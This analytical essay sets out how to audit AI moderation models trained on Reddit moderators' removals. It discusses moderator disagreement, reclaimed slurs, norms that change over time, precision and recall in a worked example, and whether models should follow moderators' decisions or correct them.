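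For quality rules, the best evidence comes from r/fantasyfootball, where moderators seem to remove questions about a member's own team. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT which comments moderators there had removed. It reached an F1 of 0.32 when given only the subreddit's name and 0.48 when also given the rules, while a model fine-tuned on that subreddit's removals reached 0.82. They singled out r/fantasyfootball because the gap was so large. Across all 97 subreddits they tested, though, the rules didn't help ChatGPT (0.68 with them and 0.70 without). GPT-5.2 did better on civility than on low-effort comments in PluRule, which is similar evidence but rests on few examples.

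The prediction about incivility is the least certain. General language models can already recognise insults as rude, and the labelled removals from other subreddits would include many of them. Errors on incivility are also the hardest to notice, because a simple comparison counts it as agreement when the model and the moderators both leave an insult up.

### Steps of the audit

An audit that could test these predictions would go as follows:

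1. Take a random sample of comments posted after the model's training data ends, including comments that moderators later removed. Wait a week or so, then record which ones are gone. Leave out comments that moderators removed only because they took down the whole thread, and mark those that a bot removed.
2. Run the model on the sample and sort the comments into four groups, according to whether the model flagged them and whether moderators removed them.
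3. Collect the comments on which the model and the moderators differ, and mix in a random selection of those on which they agree. Have two moderators judge each comment separately, with its thread but without the original outcome or the model's flag. If they disagree, a third decides.
4. Sort the differences that remain by norm, and compare them with the predictions.

It is important to leave out whole-thread removals because they depend on the thread and provide little evidence about the individual comment. Almost 40% of the comments in Alipour and colleagues' logs were included because a moderator had put the entire conversation under review. Park and colleagues' nine types of rule are a reasonable start for the final sorting, but they need an extra category for norms that don't appear in any rule.

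*Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to such a review so far. Four of the forum's 19 moderators judged 134 old comments, with two moderators judging each one. Most were comments that the moderator had never removed, approved or reported, but the researchers deliberately included five that each moderator had already reviewed. The moderators saw each comment with the one it replied to and the opening post, and they rarely needed more.

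Hiding the original outcome probably lowers agreement between moderators. Koshy and colleagues mention that on Slashdot, a technology news site, moderators who reviewed each other's decisions called 92% of them fair. A moderator may call a decision fair even if they would have decided differently, and may give a colleague's decision the benefit of the doubt when they can see it.

Outsiders will struggle to run this audit. Koshy and colleagues approached 20 subreddits, and only r/changemyview agreed to all their procedures. Most of the others were uncomfortable giving outsiders access to private moderation records. A subreddit's own moderators could run the audit more easily, because they can still read the comments they removed unless the author has deleted them.

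### A worked example

Suppose moderators audit a sample of 10,000 comments. The model flags 800, moderators had removed 300, and 180 are in both groups.

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 180 | 620 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 9,080 | 9,200 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Precision is 180/800, or 22.5%, and recall is 180/300, or 60%. On these figures, more than three-quarters of the flags look like mistakes, and few moderators would want to use the model.

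The moderators then review the 620 comments that the model flagged and nobody removed. They decide that 279 of them (45%) should have been removed. If they also stand by their removal of the other 180 flagged comments, 459 of the 800 flags were right, and precision rises to about 57%. The remaining 341 flags are real divergences, because the moderators have now read those comments and would leave them up.

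Recall is harder to correct because it depends on violations that both the model and the moderators missed, which are among the 9,080 comments that nobody flagged or removed. Suppose moderators stand by the 120 removals that the model missed. If 1% of the 9,080 comments are violations, there are 670 violations in total and recall is 69%. If 5% are violations, recall is only 44%. Moderators who read 300 of these comments would find about three violations in the first case and 15 in the second, which is enough to distinguish the two cases but not to measure recall precisely. Reading these comments is also the only part of the audit that tests the prediction about tolerated insults.

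The work is manageable for a large team. The moderators in Koshy and colleagues' study each judged about 67 comments in an average of one hour. At that pace, reviewing all 740 differences would take about 24 hours in total if pairs of moderators disagreed 14% of the time. Reviewing a random 200 of the 620 flagged comments would save much of that time. If 45% of the 200 should have been removed, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, so precision would be roughly 53% to 62%.

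The list of 341 comments is more useful than the precision figure alone. If 90 of them turn out to be harmless questions about moderators, the builders know what to fix. If the comments are spread thinly over many subjects, the model may just be poor at the task.

### How far moderators agree

No model can reproduce moderators' decisions perfectly if moderators disagree about what to decide. In Koshy and colleagues' survey, two moderators disagreed on 14% of the comments (the paper's discussion section says 16%), and the moderators disagreed with the original decision 26% of the time. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) knew of only one other study that had measured this disagreement directly. It covered another large discussion subreddit, where moderators disagreed with each other on 23% of comments.

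By a rough calculation, a model that always gave the team's usual view would match only about 78% of the recorded decisions. Suppose that each reviewer departs from that view at random, with probability *q*. Two reviewers then disagree when exactly one of them departs, which has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), or 14% if *q* is about 7.6%. For reviewers to disagree with the original decisions 26% of the time, those decisions must have departed from the usual view about 22% of the time.

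The same calculation shows why the audit needs more than one reviewer. If a single reviewer is wrong 7.6% of the time and errors are random, the majority of three is wrong only 1.6% of the time. In practice the errors aren't random, because moderators disagree mostly about hard comments, so the benefit will be smaller for those.

The 78% figure applies to the survey's 134 comments, which the researchers selected to include many reported and removed ones. A model could match far more of the decisions on a random sample, since most comments are obviously harmless, but its precision and recall would depend on the minority of comments that are not obviously harmless.

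Alipour and colleagues measured open disputes on a much larger scale, using 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits that publish their moderation logs. They counted a case as disputed if different moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions on it. About one case in seven was disputed. This figure excludes disagreements that never surfaced because only one moderator looked at the comment. The subreddits are mostly political or controversial, so the rate could be lower elsewhere.

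Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases for which moderators had given a reason, compared with 5% of the undisputed ones. Harassment and brigading, in which users of one subreddit go to another to disrupt it, were also more common among disputes. Moderators seldom disagreed about formatting, as one would expect, since anyone can check whether a comment is too short, while trolling depends on what the author intended.

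Bots caused many of the disputes. In one subreddit, AutoModerator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics searched for "tren". The paper reports that a bot took part in 46% of disputes, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot's action and ended with a human's, and these figures are hard to reconcile. In nearly all of the bot-to-human disputes, a person restored something the bot had removed. An audit that treats every bot removal as correct would penalise a model for leaving the "entrenched" comment up.

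The researchers also asked six language models to predict the final decision, using balanced data. The best, Llama 70B, had a macro F1 of 0.61 on cases that human moderators had not disputed. On cases where humans had disagreed with each other, it scored 0.51, barely better than guessing. It also scored about 0.51 on undisputed cases involving a bot. Some of those removals may have gone undisputed because nobody had checked them.

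When one human moderator reversed another, the second had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues see this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But 51 days is a small difference when some moderators have served for years, so it is weak evidence that the later decision was better. An audit shouldn't treat a moderator's decision as correct just because they have served the longest.

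### Finding the disagreements

Moderators may not know how often they disagree. Koshy, Choi and colleagues interviewed eight moderators, and five thought disagreements were rare, though some moderated with small teams or had simple rules. A moderator of r/changemyview pointed out that when one moderator makes a decision, the others seldom hear about it.

The Venire system predicts how each moderator would vote on a comment and recommends sending it to a panel when the moderators seem likely to disagree with each other or with a decision one of them has just made. Panel members can't see each other's votes until they have cast their own, which is a good rule for the audit too.

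One simulation used about 16,000 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. Sending about 30% of cases to panels made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. The best method was to call a panel when the first person's decision contradicted the predicted majority. Choosing the comments that seemed most controversial hardly helped, because a second opinion on an evenly split comment is almost equally likely to go either way. In another test, which had much less training data, crowd workers applied r/changemyview's rule against rudeness, and about 60% of cases had to go to panels.

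This suggests that the audit should have a third outcome besides "remove" and "leave up". If moderators split two to one on a comment, builders should be wary of training a model to treat the majority's decision as settled. They could mark such comments as contested and have the model send similar ones to a person.

Moderation logs alone can't supply this information, since most logged cases have only one decision. Moderators also choose which cases to handle, so the most lenient member of a team may have avoided exactly the comments on which the others want their opinion.

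### What members would remove

Members of r/changemyview mostly support its rules but often disagree with how moderators apply them. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues surveyed 798 people who had commented there. Average support was above 4 out of 5 for four of the five rules, and 3.5 for the rule against accusing others of bad faith.

Members also looked at real reported comments and said what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the moderators had done. Their opinions were only weakly or moderately related to the moderators' decisions, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.45 depending on the rule. Their predictions were hardly more accurate than their opinions. The predictions mostly matched the opinions, which suggests that members had little other information to base them on.

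The biggest gap concerned a rule that direct replies must challenge some part of the poster's view. Members rated this rule 4.5 out of 5, among the highest ratings. They predicted that moderators would remove 39% of the comments reported under it, but moderators had removed 80%. People who read the forum's visible threads greatly underestimated how strictly moderators enforce this local quality rule, and a model trained on the same threads could easily make the same mistake.

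Showing members the rules led them to count more comments as violations, which brought their total closer to the moderators'. But it didn't significantly improve their agreement with moderators about which comments broke the rules.

The survey may exaggerate the conflict. Reported comments are harder to judge than average, since someone thought each was fine to post and someone else objected. Members also answered quickly, without a moderator's responsibility for the result. But the survey may also understate the conflict, because it reached only people who still comment there and missed anyone who had left because of the moderation.

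Members' judgements aren't a clear alternative to the moderators' either, because members often disagree with each other. Pairs of members gave different answers on 30% of the comments. On the comments that moderators had also judged in the survey, members disagreed 28% of the time, twice as often as moderators did. Anyone building a model to follow the members would still have to choose which members to follow.

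### Reclaimed slurs

People who share an identity may disagree just as much. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026) examined reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. The study used 100 texts, mostly tweets, for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a homophobic slur) and the b-word. Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators judged the slurs aimed at their own communities. For each text, they said whether they would want a moderation model to report it as hate speech if the author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not.

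The table shows how much annotators agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It also shows the average gap between the share of annotators who would report a text and the text's score from Perspective, the toxicity tool.

| Slur | Agreement if author is in the group | Agreement if author is an outsider | Gap from Perspective if author is in the group | Gap from Perspective if author is an outsider |
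| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n-word | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

All the agreement scores are very low. The score for the n-word is below zero, perhaps partly because alpha can be low even when nearly everyone gives the same answer. But the other scores, and the interviews with annotators about their different experiences of the words, suggest real disagreement.

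For the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to what annotators wanted for outsiders than to what they wanted for Black authors. This fits the prediction that a model will flag friendly uses by members of the group. The pattern doesn't hold for all slurs. The scores were about equally close to what annotators wanted for outsiders and for group members for the f-word, and slightly closer to what they wanted for group members for the b-word.

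Only 21 people completed the study's task, between six and nine for each slur, and the paper is inconsistent about which slur had nine. The researchers recruited them through professional networks in AI and don't claim that the results generalise. The annotators also saw each text without its thread or the author's profile. More context might resolve some of their disagreements, such as the one over a tweet about cigarettes that used the f-slur in its British sense.

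Hiring annotators from the affected group doesn't guarantee a single right answer. If moderators of an LGBTQIA+ forum overturned a model's flags on the f-word, auditors could report that the model diverged from the moderators. To report that it diverged from the community, they would first have to ask many more members, and they might find that the community is split.

### Norms that change after training

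Some inferred norms will differ from moderators' decisions because the community's norms have changed since the model was trained. Chance and colleagues describe how American popular culture treated the f-word as acceptable in the early 2000s and reconsidered it in the mid-2010s. A model trained on old threads could learn that the word is acceptable from thousands of casual uses that nobody minded.

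Norms can also change within a few years. In Kim and colleagues' data from 2016 and 2017, the word "Trump" by itself scored an average of 0.79 for removal across subreddits, and 1.00 in r/Games. A classifier that still relied on that score would penalize comments today because moderators back then were tired of one election. Alipour and colleagues excluded data logged after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, in case language models had changed how people moderate. That makes their results easier to interpret but less informative about moderation now.

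A model's score may fall over time because norms have changed or just because people are talking about new subjects. To tell which, researchers could ask current moderators to judge a sample of comments from the training period without seeing the original outcomes. If the moderators reverse many more of the old decisions than of recent ones, the norm has probably changed. If they uphold the old decisions and the model fails only on new comments, new subjects are a more likely cause.

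A model in use can also hide a change in norms. Suppose a model removes every bare thank-you in r/AskReddit. Members stop writing them, and moderators never see one that might make them reconsider. The removals become training data for the next model, although no person made those decisions. A simple safeguard is to leave a small random share of the flagged comments for moderators to decide, without revealing that the model flagged them. Builders should also keep the model's removals separate from people's in later training data.

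### Who each error harms

In the worked example, a model that removed everything it flagged would silence people whose comments were acceptable. It would take down 341 comments that moderators would keep, to catch 279 more violations. The harm depends on what those comments are and who wrote them. Few people would suffer much if most were weak jokes, but if they came mainly from Black members talking to each other, the model would be pushing one group out of the conversation. Chance and colleagues connect their results for the n-word to reports from Black users who censor themselves to avoid removal.

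Members see the violations that moderators miss, and Park, Seering and Bernstein cite research showing that people are more likely to behave badly when they see others do it. A model that has learned to treat insults as ordinary wouldn't make this worse by itself, but moderators who trusted it might read fewer comments and so miss more violations.

A model can also make a contested practice hard to change. If a team of moderators splits two to one over whether a sarcastic remark is rude, they can argue about it again when the next case comes up. Once a model applies the majority's view to every such remark, the team may not get another case to discuss. Members who disagree would have to persuade someone to retrain the model, and they may not know that the decision was ever close.

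Precision and recall don't show who is harmed by these errors, so an audit should report both measures separately for the groups most likely to be affected. This is difficult when authors are pseudonymous, and trying to infer their identities would create a privacy problem.

### Following moderators or correcting them

The main argument for following moderators is that they are responsible for the forum and know things that builders don't. They can see an author's history and remember the quarrel that led to a rule. One moderator told Koshy and colleagues that r/changemyview banned accusations of bad faith because so many users did not consider them rude. A model corrected to match majority opinion would defeat this rule's purpose. Members can also leave for a forum they prefer, and moderators may have good reasons to put long-standing members ahead of newcomers.

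Overruling moderators also raises a practical problem, because builders then need something to replace the moderators' judgement. Members' opinions are divided, so builders would most likely use their own view of good conversation, which nobody in the subreddit chose.

The first reason to correct moderators' decisions is that they are inconsistent. A model trained on the raw record learns from AutoModerator's bad filters and from decisions a moderator made while irritable, as well as from the team's considered judgement. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of Reddit users whose posts had recently been removed called the decision unfair. Those users had a stake in the outcome, but in the researchers' own survey, members judging other people's comments also wanted fewer removals than moderators had made. Moderators also have a personal interest in some decisions, most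 obviously those about criticism of themselves.

Builders can avoid much of this conflict by following what moderators decide on review instead of what they happened to remove. The 279 comments in the worked example are violations by the moderators' own judgement, so a model that flags them corrects the removal record without overruling the moderators. For the 341 comments that moderators would knowingly keep, builders should normally accept the decision and retrain the model.

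Moderators' considered judgement shouldn't settle every case. Moderators are poor judges of complaints about themselves, and a team with no Black or gay members may be a poor judge of reclaimed slurs. In these cases the model should leave the comment up and send it to a person, ideally not the moderator it criticises. Moderators could also publish how often the audit found them divided on each rule, since members can't object to a practice they don't know about. Members of r/changemyview supported a rule while greatly underestimating how strictly moderators enforced it.
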